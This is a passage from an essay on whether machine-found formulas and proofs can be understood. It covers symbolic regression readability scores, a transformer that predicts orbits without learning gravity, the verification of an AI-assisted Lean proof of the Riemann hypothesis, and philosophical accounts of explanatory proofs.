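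They generated 1,000 random formulas and wrote two multiple-choice questions about each. The simulatability questions asked for an output or a graph. One gave the formula (5x₁ + 1)/cos(x₂ − 3.14), with x₁ = 8 and x₂ = 6.28, and asked whether the result was closest to −410, −41, 410 or −20.5. The numerator is 41 and the denominator is almost exactly −1, so the answer is −41. The decomposability questions asked how a formula behaves as one variable changes. One asked whether 5√sin(x − 3.14) is bounded and always defined when x runs from −1 to 1. It is bounded, but it is undefined for positive x because it requires the square root of a negative number. This version of decomposability is narrower than Lipton's, under which a person should be able to say what each part of a formula means.

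The survey went to university departments, Reddit and Twitter, and 334 people responded. Each answered eight questions, for a total of 2,672 answers, and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4. Virgolin and colleagues then described every formula by four counts: its size in symbols, its operations, its non-arithmetic operations (such as sines and square roots), and the number of times one non-arithmetic operation applies directly to another. They pooled the answers for formulas with the same four counts and dropped any group with fewer than ten answers, which left 73 data points. For each one they multiplied the share of correct answers by the average confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The best linear fit, as a percentage, was

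score = 79.1 − 0.2 · (size) − 0.5 · (operations) − 3.4 · (non-arithmetic operations) − 4.5 · (consecutive compositions of these).

When they predicted each data point from a fit to the other 72, the R-squared was 0.545, so the four counts accounted for a little over half of the variation.

The formula x₁·x₂ + 3 has five symbols, including two arithmetic operations, so its learned score is 79.1 − 1.0 − 1.0 = 77.1. The formula sin(cos(√x)) has only four symbols, but three are non-arithmetic operations. If we count two compositions, the cosine of a root and the sine of a cosine, its score is 79.1 − 0.8 − 1.5 − 10.2 − 9.0 = 57.6. A program that minimises size would choose sin(cos(√x)), but most readers would not. Wrapping a formula in one more sine lowers the score by at least 4.1 points, while adding one more variable with a plus sign lowers it by only 0.9.

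Virgolin and colleagues next had a genetic programming system optimize for the learned score as well as low error, and compared it with a version that optimized for small size and low error. They ran each version 50 times on each of 13 datasets, five artificial and eight real. Each run produced a set of formulas with the best trade-offs it had found between the two objectives. Among the most accurate formulas in these sets, those found with the learned score had significantly lower error on the training data for 12 of the 13 datasets, and on unseen data for nine. On data about the energy needed to cool buildings, the median training error was 0.099 with the learned score and 0.149 with size. The formulas found with the learned score were often slightly longer, but typically had fewer non-arithmetic operations and less nesting.

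The score made formulas more accurate, although it was meant to make them readable. Virgolin and colleagues attribute this to the score's use of four counts, which lets more kinds of formula survive side by side than a score based on size alone, so the search is less likely to settle too early on a poor one. The gain in accuracy is therefore no evidence that the formulas were easier to understand. Virgolin and colleagues judged from examples that they were, but didn't run a second survey to check.

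The learned score also depends only on a formula's syntax, a limit that more respondents wouldn't remove. The pendulum formula, written as 6.28 · √(L/g), has six symbols, three operations and one square root, and it scores 73.0. The expression L − g scores higher, at 78.0, although it is meaningless because it subtracts an acceleration from a length. Survey respondents saw only variables called x, so their answers could not reflect what a variable stands for.

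### Formulas before an expert judge

A 2022 symbolic regression competition consulted someone who knew the subject. *Interpretable Symbolic Regression for Data Science* (de Franca, Virgolin and colleagues, 2023) describes the competition, and *SRBench++* (de Franca, Virgolin and colleagues, 2024) gives a fuller account. Thirteen teams entered programs without knowing what data would be used. In one part, the programs had to predict COVID-19 cases, hospitalisations and deaths in New York state, using daily figures from August 2020 to April 2022 and data on vaccinations, mask mandates and school closures. According to the 2024 account, they predicted two weeks ahead from the previous two weeks of data.

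Each program ran ten times on each task, and its most accurate formula went to the infectious disease expert M. S. Majumder. Majumder saw the formula, the name of the program, scores for accuracy and simplicity, and graphs comparing the predictions with what happened. For each formula, Majumder rated the statement "I trust this model" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The final score was the harmonic mean of accuracy, simplicity and trust, an average that drops sharply if any of the three is low.

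A program called uDSR came first with 5.75, followed by QLattice with 5.21 and geneticengine with 4.99. E2ET came last of the eight ranked programs, with 2.72. Several programs predicted well, but uDSR did so with a plausible and fairly simple formula, which was linear apart from one product of two variables.

With only one judge, we can't tell how much the ratings reflect the formulas and how much they reflect Majumder's taste. Majumder could also see how accurate each formula was, so a high rating might mean only that the graph looked good. Trust also doesn't require understanding, since people trust plenty of forecasts they couldn't explain. de Franca and colleagues acknowledge that an expert first has to decide what counts as interpretable, and that comparing every pair of formulas would have taken far too long. The result shows that a specialist can be asked to judge formulas, and that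 a formula can do well on accuracy, brevity and an expert's trust together, but it doesn't establish which program produces the most interpretable formulas.

The organisers also criticised their own measure of simplicity, which counted symbols. By that measure, f(g(h(x))) has four symbols and f(x) + h(x)·g(x) has eight, but the longer formula can be easier to reason about.

Another part of the contest used artificial data, so the organisers knew the right answer. One task supplied twenty variables, but only the odd-numbered ones mattered. The formula with the best combined score was 7.1x₁ + x₂x₃ + 0.27x₆²x₇. It is short and easy to calculate with, but x₂ and x₆ are noise, so a scientist looking for a mechanism behind it would be trying to explain relationships that don't exist.

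### Right orbits and a wrong law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions were extremely accurate, with an R-squared above 0.9999 on solar systems it had not seen. They wanted to know whether it had also learned Newton's law of gravity, under which the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them.

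To find out, they trained the network further on examples of the true forces and had it predict the size of the force in new cases. They then ran symbolic regression on those predictions, to find the law that the network was in effect using. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different laws, including

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁).

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. The first one shown has five symbols, while Newton's law has seven if we write r² as r·r.

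When Vafa and colleagues replaced the network with a simple predictor that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, the same formula search returned Newton's law for all five samples, so the search was not at fault.

The network correctly predicted where the planets would go but got the forces wrong, and the strange formulas describe those wrong forces. Süel's equations agreed with the measurements, so biologists had reason to keep looking for their meaning. There is no reason to look for the meaning of cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)) as a law of gravity, because it is false. The experiment shows that a model can predict one quantity very well without having found the law behind it.

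In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) worked out much of what had gone wrong. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 bins instead of as an ordinary number. At the start of training it treated neighbouring bins as unrelated symbols, and it never learned an accurate map of space, so it could hardly learn a law that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues used simpler orbits, gave their networks the plain coordinates, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

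This was still not enough to produce Newton's law. A network given a planet's last 100 positions behaved more like Kepler's laws, which describe orbits as ellipses. From its internal activity, researchers could recover the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R-squared about 0.998), but the forces less well (about 0.9). When they limited the network to the last two positions, they could recover the forces almost perfectly instead (about 0.999). Newton's laws need only two positions close together in time to determine the next, so a network with so little history has to compute something like a force.

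The network that fitted ellipses made better predictions, because an ellipse drawn through many points is less sensitive to noise. If Liu and colleagues had chosen by accuracy alone, they would have picked the network that represented forces less well. They speculate that the force-based network would do better in situations unlike its training data. Neither network produces an equation. The researchers also had to know about forces to look for them, and someone studying an unknown system would not know what to look for.

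### Steering the search

Researchers have also tried to build knowledge of the subject into the search. The oldest method is to forbid certain formulas. A program that tracks units would reject L − g immediately, despite its score of 78.0. *Auditable unit-aware thresholds in symbolic regression via logistic-gated operators* describes other restrictions, including rules about which kinds of quantity an operation may combine and searches for counterexamples to a property the formula must have. For example, someone modeling a population might require that the predicted population never be negative.

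A newer approach uses language models, which have absorbed a great deal of science from text. Usually the language model proposes candidate equations, and another program adjusts their constants and tests them, as *SymbolicLM* (2026) explains. *Discovery of Interpretable Physical Laws in Materials via Language-Model-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) uses a language model's knowledge to guide a formula search in materials science, and reports that this overcomes the tendency of ordinary symbolic regression to produce complicated, unphysical expressions. *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) also trains the language model during the search, penalising the particular symbols that make up redundant terms. On standard tests, this method recovered more of the correct equations than any other method it was compared with.

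Recovering the correct equation is still much harder than fitting the data. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) compared seven methods on physics problems with known answers. Its main method had a normalised error of about 0.00002 on test data, where always guessing the average would give about 1, and it did almost as well on data outside its training range. Yet it found the exact formula less than 3% of the time, and the best of the seven found it 5% of the time. On average, the main method's formulas included only about 54% of the correct terms. A formula can therefore fit almost perfectly, even on unfamiliar data, when many of its terms are wrong, so a scientist who took each term as evidence of a mechanism would often be misled.

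The surest way to get a formula that can be interpreted is to build it from a library in which every term describes a recognised mechanism. Rowan and Doostan discuss this approach and note that it works only where people already know the mechanisms. Language models probably have a milder form of the same limitation, since they learn which equations are plausible from equations that people have already written. The unfamiliar term λ₄|∂c/∂x|c, for example, would pass a check on units, because the fitted constant λ₄ can have whatever units are needed. But a language model might well steer the search away from it because it is unlike the terms in existing equations, which is also why an engineer doesn't recognise it. This does no harm if the term is only a product of noise, but if it is the first sign of a new mechanism, the search will have removed it before any scientist could see it.

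## Proofs that no person can read

A valid proof, unlike a formula fitted to data, can't fail on the next case. But mathematicians still expect a proof to be surveyable, meaning that a person can read it through and check it as a whole.

The numbers 1 to 5 can't be split into two groups, A and B, so that neither group contains numbers with a + b = c, where a and b may be the same number. If A is the group that contains 1, then 2 has to go into B, because 1 + 1 = 2. Then 4 has to go into A, because 2 + 2 = 4, and 5 into B, because 1 + 4 = 5. But 3 can't go into A, because 1 + 3 = 4, or into B, because 2 + 3 = 5. Anyone can read and check this proof in a minute.

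With five groups, you can sort the numbers from 1 to 160 in this way, but not the numbers from 1 to 161. The proof again works through the possibilities until each one fails. It is 2 petabytes long, or about 70 gigabytes compressed, according to *Truth Without Comprehension* (Yu and Jia, 2025). Its plan is no harder to grasp than the plan for two groups, but it has too many cases for a person to read.

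Other proofs are unsurveyable because they have too many steps. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture fills a few hundred pages of ordinary mathematical writing. The formal version has about half a million lines, which the checking program expands into hundreds of millions of elementary steps. Yu and Jia assume a person can read 1,000 steps an hour. At that speed, a billion-step proof would take a million hours to read, or 500 years of full-time work.

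A proof can also lack any account of its plan. The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, takes about ten thousand journal pages, but mathematicians can describe its main stages and explain what each contributes. The proof would be much harder to understand from its elementary steps alone. Even a one-page proof is hard to grasp as a whole without a stated plan, because a reader can confirm every line and still not know which lines matter.

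Yu and Jia worry that machine proofs may resist summary. Removing one small step can break a formal proof, and logicians have shown that some true statements have no short proof within a given system. But a summary for human readers doesn't have to pass the checker, and nobody has shown that any famous theorem proved by machine is one of these statements. Pruning removed more than half the lines of the formal proof about sphere packing in 24 dimensions, and the proof still passed.

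### From four colours to 200 terabytes

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries with a shared border have different colours. They supposed that some map needs five colours, and considered the smallest such map. That map would have to contain at least one of 1,936 arrangements of neighbouring countries, by Yu and Jia's count. For each arrangement, a computer verified that you could simplify the map at that spot, colour the simpler map with four colours, and adapt the colouring to the original. Four colours would therefore be enough for the original map too, which is a contradiction. Mathematicians could follow this plan, but they couldn't check all the cases by hand.

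The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that accepting Appel and Haken's result meant changing what counts as a proof. He held that proofs are convincing, surveyable and possible to formalise, and theirs was not surveyable because no person could check all of it. He imagined a Martian mathematician called Simon, so gifted that other Martians come to accept "Simon says" as a justification for results too long to write out, and citing a computer has the same form. Tymoczko granted that there is good evidence for the reliability of computers, but this evidence comes from experience, so he concluded that mathematicians now knew a theorem partly by experiment.

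Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying a proof is how people find out whether it is correct, not part of what makes it a proof. On this view, computers give mathematicians a new way to check proofs but don't change the concept of proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker, also in 1980, denied that the reliance on experience was new. Someone adding a column of figures on paper also has to trust that they followed the method correctly.

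Teller's reply seems to be a good answer to the claim that the concept of proof had changed. Detlefsen and Luker's seems less complete, because other people can repeat a sum on paper in an afternoon, but nobody could repeat Appel and Haken's computation by hand. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the theorem, so mathematicians no longer had to trust programs that Appel and Haken had written specially for it, though they still had to trust a proof checker.

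In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek settled a question about Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 with a² + b² = c². They showed that you can colour the numbers from 1 to 7,824 red or blue so that no triple is all one colour, but that you can't do this for the numbers from 1 to 7,825. There are more than 10^2,355 ways to colour 7,825 numbers, far too many to try one at a time, so their program worked out the consequences of each choice. If 3 and 4 are red, for example, 5 must be blue, and if 12 is also blue, 13 must be red. When such consequences contradict each other, the program can rule out a vast number of colourings at once.

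The record of the search took up about 200 terabytes, and Yu and Jia report that replaying it still takes about two days on a computing cluster. They point out that checking random samples would help little. A single colouring that worked would refute the theorem, and even billions of samples would almost certainly miss it.

### The Riemann hypothesis as proved

The Riemann zeta function begins as a sum,

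ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …,

which has a finite value when s is a complex number with real part greater than 1. A standard method extends the function to every complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and all the other negative even numbers. The theorem is that every other zero has real part ½.

The zeros determine how far the primes stray from their expected frequency. Lowell Schoenfeld proved in 1976 that, if the Riemann hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to x differs from a standard estimate, the logarithmic integral, by less than √x · log x / (8π) whenever x is at least 2,657. When x is a million, the estimate is about 78,628 and the true number is 78,498, so the difference is about 130, within the bound of about 550. Mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that assume the Riemann hypothesis (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of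 the Riemann hypothesis*), and these now hold without that assumption.

Alpöge released the proof on 20 November 2026. His timeline, which Mowshowitz summarises, runs from 6 October to 16 November. He also announced a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns a larger family of functions. But in their statement, the Lean and Mathlib communities certify only the original hypothesis.

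Mowshowitz also quotes Alpöge's short sketch of the idea. The argument derives from Sergei Stepanov's proof of a simpler version of the hypothesis, in which polynomials replace whole numbers. Stepanov's method limits how many points a curve can have by building a function that has a repeated zero at each of them. For example, a polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros. If each one counts ten times, because the first nine derivatives are also zero there, the polynomial has at most ten different zeros.

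Whole numbers have no obvious derivatives, so Alpöge and Claude needed a substitute for the repeated zeros. They used a chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the primes and their powers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X, which is 1,000 lifts when X is a million.

A specialist can learn from this sketch where the main idea came from, but not how the 17 million lines derive the theorem from it. Alpöge said he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics in the proof, and that Claude was the expert on some of it.

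### Four checks in a day

*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard posted four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities used them as their criteria.

They had to establish that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis. Instead of writing his own version, Alpöge used the one already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that produced it. In words, the statement is that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, then s has real part ½. The formula uses n + 1 because Lean counts 0 as a natural number. The statement excludes 1 because Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib has to assign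 a value to ζ(1), where the actual zeta function is undefined.

They also had to establish that the library compiles, meaning that Lean can process all the files without an error. Dozens of people reported that it did, and they obtained the same export file, a bare record of the proof's logical steps, so everyone who then checked the proof was checking the same thing.

A library can compile and still prove the wrong theorem. For instance, its author might have changed a definition so that a statement that looks like the Riemann hypothesis is trivially true. To rule this out, the communities stated the theorem in a separate file using only Mathlib. Two independent tools then compared that statement with the one Alpöge's library proves, and the statements matched exactly.

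Finally, the proof had to be valid. Lean's official kernel accepted the exported steps, and so did several separately written checkers. Two of these, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs of their reliability. Lean files can contain programs that run during compilation, and a malicious program might interfere with the result. An export file contains nothing that can run, so no such program could affect the checkers.

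This largely answers Yu and Jia's worry that people end up trusting verifiers nobody can verify. They mention a bug that once let the proof assistant Coq certify incorrect theorems, and the 1994 Pentium chip that made mistakes in division. Either could mislead someone who relied on one program or one computer, but the people who checked this proof used many of both.

### The page counts

News reports said that a written version of the proof would be more than 250,000 pages long. The figure comes from a footnote in Alpöge's announcement, where he says he produced a document of that length for his own amusement. Its first theorem began with the observation that a number other than ½ is either greater or less than ½. Landymore quotes his explanation, in the main text, that he released only the Lean code because it would be wrong to post a "massive unreadable travesty".

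Three days later he apologised and said that the figure had been a joke (Imperatrice, *« C’était une blague »*, 2026). He had thought the number too absurd for anyone to take seriously, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Claude攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026). He also admitted that the code was messy and full of redundancies. When some readers took this as a confession that the proof was wrong, he posted again to say that he had meant only the code's organisation and wasn't withdrawing the result.

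Landymore puts the real length at 60,000 pages, but doesn't quote Alpöge or name a source. Neither figure is a good guide to how much mathematics the theorem needs, because a language model can produce text of almost any length, and Alpöge expects most of the proof to turn out to be unnecessary.

The Lean certificate would not have covered a machine-written document either. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result came with both a written proof and a Lean proof. According to Torres's summary, a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the two do not correspond, so successfully checking the Lean proof doesn't establish that the written one is correct. Alpöge avoided this problem by publishing only the code.

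### What people had understood by early December

On the day of the release, the mathematician Terence Tao ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well digested they were, Torres reports. A readable proof about the Euler equations came first, a readable but incomplete one about the Navier–Stokes equations came second, and the Riemann proof came last. A first look suggested that the Riemann proof used much of the Langlands program, a large body of theory connecting number theory with the study of symmetry. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said it drew on most of the number theory of the previous 50 years.

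Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, tried to measure this breadth. With Claude's help, he sorted the steps of five formal proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof had steps in 12 fields, more than any of the others, and 29% of the links between its steps joined different fields. Zador, who is not a mathematician, assigned each file to a field based on the file's name and the names of the results inside it. His map therefore shows which subjects the proof mentions, but not how the argument uses them.

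Buzzard's remark that nobody knows why the theorem is true dates from the week after the release. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about the proof. Specialists were therefore explaining the proof to one another within two weeks of the release, but Zador describes mathematicians as still working to understand it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected distilling the ideas to take years. Alpöge's intuition was that others would simplify the argument massively, probably at once.

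### Whether it is a proof

De Toffoli and Duede hold that the purpose of a proof is to give people a reason to believe a theorem without relying on anyone's word, because they can in principle check it for themselves. To do that, people have to be able to grasp the argument and communicate it, so a proof has to be intelligible and shareable. Nobody has grasped the 17 million lines, so the lines lack something a proof needs, however many programs accept them.

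Much depends on what "in principle" means. Each line of the Lean code follows from earlier ones by rules that a person can learn. Someone who read one line every ten seconds as a full-time job would finish in about 24 years. If that is too long to count as readable in principle, the ten thousand pages on finite simple groups may be too long as well, at least for one reader. De Toffoli and Duede could reply that a community can survey a proof that is too long for any one person. Different experts understand different parts of the classification and can explain them to anyone who asks. In November, there were no such experts for much of the Riemann proof, though there may be in the future.

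People also probably don't have to understand an argument to check it for themselves. Anyone with a suitable computer can download the library and run a checker on it without taking Alpöge's word for anything. They do have to trust the checker and the computer, which brings back Tymoczko's question about Simon. If trusting an instrument is like trusting a person, the Lean proof gives people only testimony. If it is more like trusting your own pencil and paper, as Detlefsen and Luker's reply suggests, people who run the checker have their own reason to believe the theorem, even though they don't understand the proof.

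Yu and Jia propose a compromise in which every reader can get a version of the proof that fits their time and stays close enough to the original. It would replace long branches of the argument with cryptographic hashes, short codes used to check whether anyone has altered the missing parts. But readers can't learn from a hash what the missing part contains, so they still have to trust a machine for it. Yu and Jia also acknowledge that there is no standard way to measure how much meaning a shortened version has lost.

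Hales wrote six weeks before the Riemann proof appeared, so he was not responding to it or to De Toffoli and Duede. He values mathematics for its consistency and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". His experience with the Kepler conjecture helps to explain why. After he announced his proof in 1998, twelve referees spent years on it and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct, but could not check all the computer calculations. He then led the project to formalise the proof.

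The case for putting reliability first is that people build on theorems and usually need to know only that they are true. Schoenfeld's bound on the primes now holds whether or not anyone can explain why the Riemann hypothesis is true. Human readers also make mistakes, as De Toffoli and Duede accept. On the day that Alpöge released his code, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis, written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it, as Torres recounts. Masullo's draft was far less reliable than Alpöge's code, although it was far more readable. Still, people who find a gap in a written argument can discuss how to repair it and may learn something even if they fail.

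De Toffoli and Duede mainly dispute whether people know the Riemann hypothesis in the way mathematicians have usually known theorems, with a reason they can follow for themselves, rather than whether it is true. They warn that formal proofs are "no panacea for error", but their argument would be the same if there were no risk of error. They are right about nearly everyone, although most mathematicians also know the classification of finite simple groups only at second hand.

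Much of the remaining dispute is about the word "proof". If people spoke instead of a certificate that a theorem is true and an argument that mathematicians can follow, Hales could agree with De Toffoli and Duede that Alpöge and Claude had produced the certificate but not yet the argument. They might still disagree about which matters more, and defining "proof" can't settle that.

People care about the word partly because mathematicians have traditionally given most of the credit for a theorem to whoever proves it first. De Toffoli and Duede treat complaints about credit and conduct as separate from their own argument. They mention the Leiden Declaration of June 2026, a set of guidelines for using AI in mathematics that includes a call to "affirm the humanity of authorship". In a lecture at that summer's International Congress of Mathematicians, which McBurnett quotes, Tao argued that the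 profession should put less emphasis on being first and more on digesting proofs. On that view, whoever makes the 17 million lines readable will deserve a large share of the credit, and Alpöge has said he intends to try.

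## Proofs that show why a theorem is true

Someone could read all 17 million lines of the Riemann proof and still not know why the theorem is true. In 1985 the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, then a new graduate student, worked through a handwritten proof by Johan Håstad until he felt he had checked every step. When he started to present it, his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition instead of the details. "I had nothing," Fortnow writes in *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026). He says he didn't really understand the result until years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof.

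An explanatory proof shows why a theorem is true, not only that it is true. Håstad's proof was long and messy, but very short proofs can also fail to explain.

### The same sum, proved twice

The sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n is n(n + 1)/2. For n = 4, that is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10.

One proof uses induction. The formula is right for n = 1, because 1 · 2/2 = 1. Suppose it is right for some number k. Adding the next number, k + 1, gives

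k(k + 1)/2 + (k + 1) = (k + 1)(k + 2)/2,

which is what the formula says for k + 1. So the formula holds for 2 because it holds for 1, for 3 because it holds for 2, and so on without end.

The other proof writes the sum forwards and then backwards underneath:

1 + 2 + 3 + … + n
n + (n − 1) + (n − 2) + … + 1

Every column adds up to n + 1, and there are n columns, so the two rows together add up to n(n + 1). Each row adds up to half of that, or n(n + 1)/2.

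Both proofs are valid and take a minute to read. But to use induction you need to know the formula already, and you learn only that the algebra works out. The pairing proof can lead you to the formula even if you have never seen it. It also explains each part of the formula: n + 1 is the total of each column, n is the number of columns, and we divide by 2 because we added every number twice.

The pairing proof also shows what the result depends on. The columns all have the same total because the numbers go up in equal steps. The odd numbers 1, 3, 5 and 7 also go up in equal steps, so each of the four columns adds up to 8, and the sum is half of 32, or 16. The method fails for the squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 because their steps are unequal, and their columns add up to 17, 13, 13 and 17.

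The philosopher Marc Lange argued in *Why Proofs by Mathematical Induction Are Generally Not Explanatory* (2009) that the problem is induction itself. You could prove the formula for 5 instead of 1, then step upwards from 5 and downwards to 1. If the ordinary proof explains the theorem, the case of 1 helps to explain the case of 5, and if the other proof explains it, the case of 5 helps to explain the case of 1. Lange holds that explanations can't be circular and sees no reason to prefer either proof, so he concludes that neither explains the theorem. Alan Baker replied in 2010 that the ordinary proof is preferable because it needs only one kind of step.

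Some inductive proofs do seem to explain. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, you move a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. With one more disc underneath, you have to move the n smaller discs out of the way, move the largest, and move the n discs onto it, which takes 2(2ⁿ − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 moves. This inductive step shows why the number of moves roughly doubles with each disc. The induction for the sum is less enlightening because nothing in it gives a reason like that.

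### Steiner, Kitcher and Lange

Mark Steiner, in *Mathematical Explanation* (1978), held that an explanatory proof relies on a characterising property, which distinguishes something mentioned in the theorem from other members of the same family. The proof should make clear that the result depends on this property. Readers should also be able to substitute another member of the family, keep the plan of the proof, and see how the theorem changes.

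The irrationality of √2 is a good case for him. If √2 were a fraction a/b, then a² would equal 2b². Squaring a number doubles how often each prime occurs in it, so the prime 2 occurs an even number of times in a² but an odd number of times in 2b². A whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so a² and 2b² can't be equal. The same proof works for √3 if we count threes instead of twos. It doesn't work for √4, because 4 contributes two 2s and both counts are even. This is as it should be, since √4 is 2.

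Michael Resnik and David Kushner (1987), in *Explanation, Independence and Realism in Mathematics*, used the intermediate value theorem to object to Steiner's test. The theorem is that an unbroken curve which starts below zero and ends above it must equal zero somewhere. To prove it, let c be the smallest number with no negative points of the curve to its right. If the curve were negative at c, it would still be negative slightly further right, which contradicts the choice of c. If it were positive at c, it would already be positive slightly further left, so c would not be the smallest such number. The curve is therefore zero at c. Resnik and Kushner found it hard to see how anyone could follow this proof and still ask why the theorem is true, yet they thought the proof failed Steiner's test. Even if the characterising property is taken to be the absence of gaps in the real numbers, substituting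 the fractions, which do have gaps, makes the theorem fail without producing an altered theorem. For example, x² − 2 is negative at 1 and positive at 2, but no fraction makes it zero.

Philip Kitcher argued in the 1980s that whether a proof explains depends on how it relates to other proofs. In his account, a proof is an instance of an argument pattern, a template with blanks and rules for filling them. The best set of patterns yields the most results from the fewest templates, provided the templates are too strict to yield any conclusion one likes. A proof explains if its pattern belongs to the best set. This fits how mathematicians value a method that settles many problems at once.

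Kitcher's account also has an awkward consequence, which Johannes Hafner and Paolo Mancosu pointed out in *Beyond Unification* (2008). Alfred Tarski found a single mechanical procedure that decides every statement about the real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication, order and ordinary logic. For example, it reduces the question of when x² + bx + c = 0 has a real solution to whether b² − 4c is at least 0. One strict pattern therefore covers a whole field, so on Kitcher's account its proofs should be the explanatory ones. Mathematicians in the field don't treat them that way, and they keep looking for other proofs of results that the procedure can already reach. Kitcher could add a condition to exclude Tarski's procedure, but then unification alone would no longer determine which proofs are explanatory.

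Lange's own account, in *Aspects of Mathematical Explanation* (2014), starts from something striking about the theorem. One of his examples uses a calculator's keypad. Press three digits in a straight line, then the same three backwards, as in 147741. There are sixteen such numbers, and 37 divides them all. You could prove this by doing sixteen divisions, but it would still look like a coincidence. A better proof notes that the three digits always go up or down in equal steps, so they are a, a + d and a + 2d. The number is then

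111,111a + 12,210d = 1,221(91a + 10d),

and 1,221 is 33 · 37. The striking thing was that all sixteen numbers behave alike, and this proof derives it from something else they all share.

The striking feature can also be a symmetry. The equation x² − 2x + 5 = 0 has the solutions 1 + 2i and 1 − 2i, and the complex solutions of any polynomial equation with real coefficients come in such mirrored pairs. You can check this by calculation, but Lange prefers to point out that i and −i both square to −1 and that the equation does not distinguish between them, so whatever holds for one solution holds for its mirror image. He thinks there is nothing to explain when a result has no striking feature, such as the fact that the integral of x³ − 5x + 2 from 1 to 3 is 4.

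The irrationality of √2 fits Lange's account less well than Steiner's. The theorem has no obvious symmetry or apparent coincidence, but counting the factors of 2 still seems to explain it. Lange could reply that the odd and even counts become striking once someone points them out. That may be right, but then whether a proof explains a theorem depends partly on what the reader has noticed.

### Whose question

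Bas van Fraassen built his account of scientific explanation in *The Scientific Image* (1980) around that dependence. He argued that a why-question has a fact to be explained, a set of alternatives to that fact, and a standard for what counts as a relevant reason. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why Adam ate it rather than someone else, or why he ate the apple rather than a pear, and a good answer to one of these questions doesn't answer the other.

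People can ask different questions about the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n. Someone may ask why it is a little more than n²/2. The best answer is probably a picture of an n by n square of dots. The sum is the number of dots on or below the diagonal, which is half the square plus half the diagonal, or n²/2 + n/2. Someone who has checked this formula up to n = 50 may ask why it never fails for larger n, and induction answers that quite well. Resnik and Kushner drew on van Fraassen to argue that a proof is explanatory only as an answer to somebody's question.

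Kitcher and Wesley Salmon replied in 1987 that van Fraassen had put no limit on what can count as relevant. An astrologer thinks the planets' positions are relevant to the date of someone's death, and by the astrologer's standard they explain it. So van Fraassen's account needs some restriction on which standards are acceptable, which brings back the problem that Steiner, Kitcher and Lange were trying to solve.

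If van Fraassen is even partly right, no fixed list of properties will pick out the explanatory proofs for every reader. Anyone who wants an explanatory proof from a machine would have to say who will read it and what puzzles them. Explanation is still not a matter of taste, because once the reader and the question are settled, it is a fact that the picture of dots answers the first question above and the induction doesn't.

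### Asking mathematicians

Philosophers in this debate have mostly relied on their own reactions to a few examples. For *Beauty Is Not Simplicity* (2015), Matthew Inglis and Andrew Aberdein instead asked 255 mathematicians to think of a proof they had recently read or refereed and rate how accurately 80 adjectives described it. Inglis and Aberdein then used factor analysis, which identifies groups of words whose ratings rise and fall together, and found four main dimensions, which they called aesthetics, intricacy, utility and precision.

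Whether mathematicians called a proof "beautiful" was almost entirely unrelated to whether they called it "simple", which suggests that simplicity isn't what makes proofs beautiful to them. So we can't rely on a score that rewards short, simple proofs to find the ones mathematicians admire.

Everyone in the survey chose their own proof, so it shows how mathematicians use words, but not whether two of them would describe the same proof the same way. Inglis and Aberdein tested that in *Diversity in Proof Appraisal* (2016) by giving a group of mathematicians the same proof. The mathematicians disagreed widely about it on all four dimensions.

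Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematicians' Assessments of the Explanatory Value of Proofs*, found something very different. They gave 38 mathematicians several proofs of the same proposition and used comparative judgement, in which a judge sees two items at a time and only has to say which is better, here which proof explains more. A statistical model turns the choices into a score for each proof. In the usual model, the chance that a judge prefers a proof with score a to one with score b is

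1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

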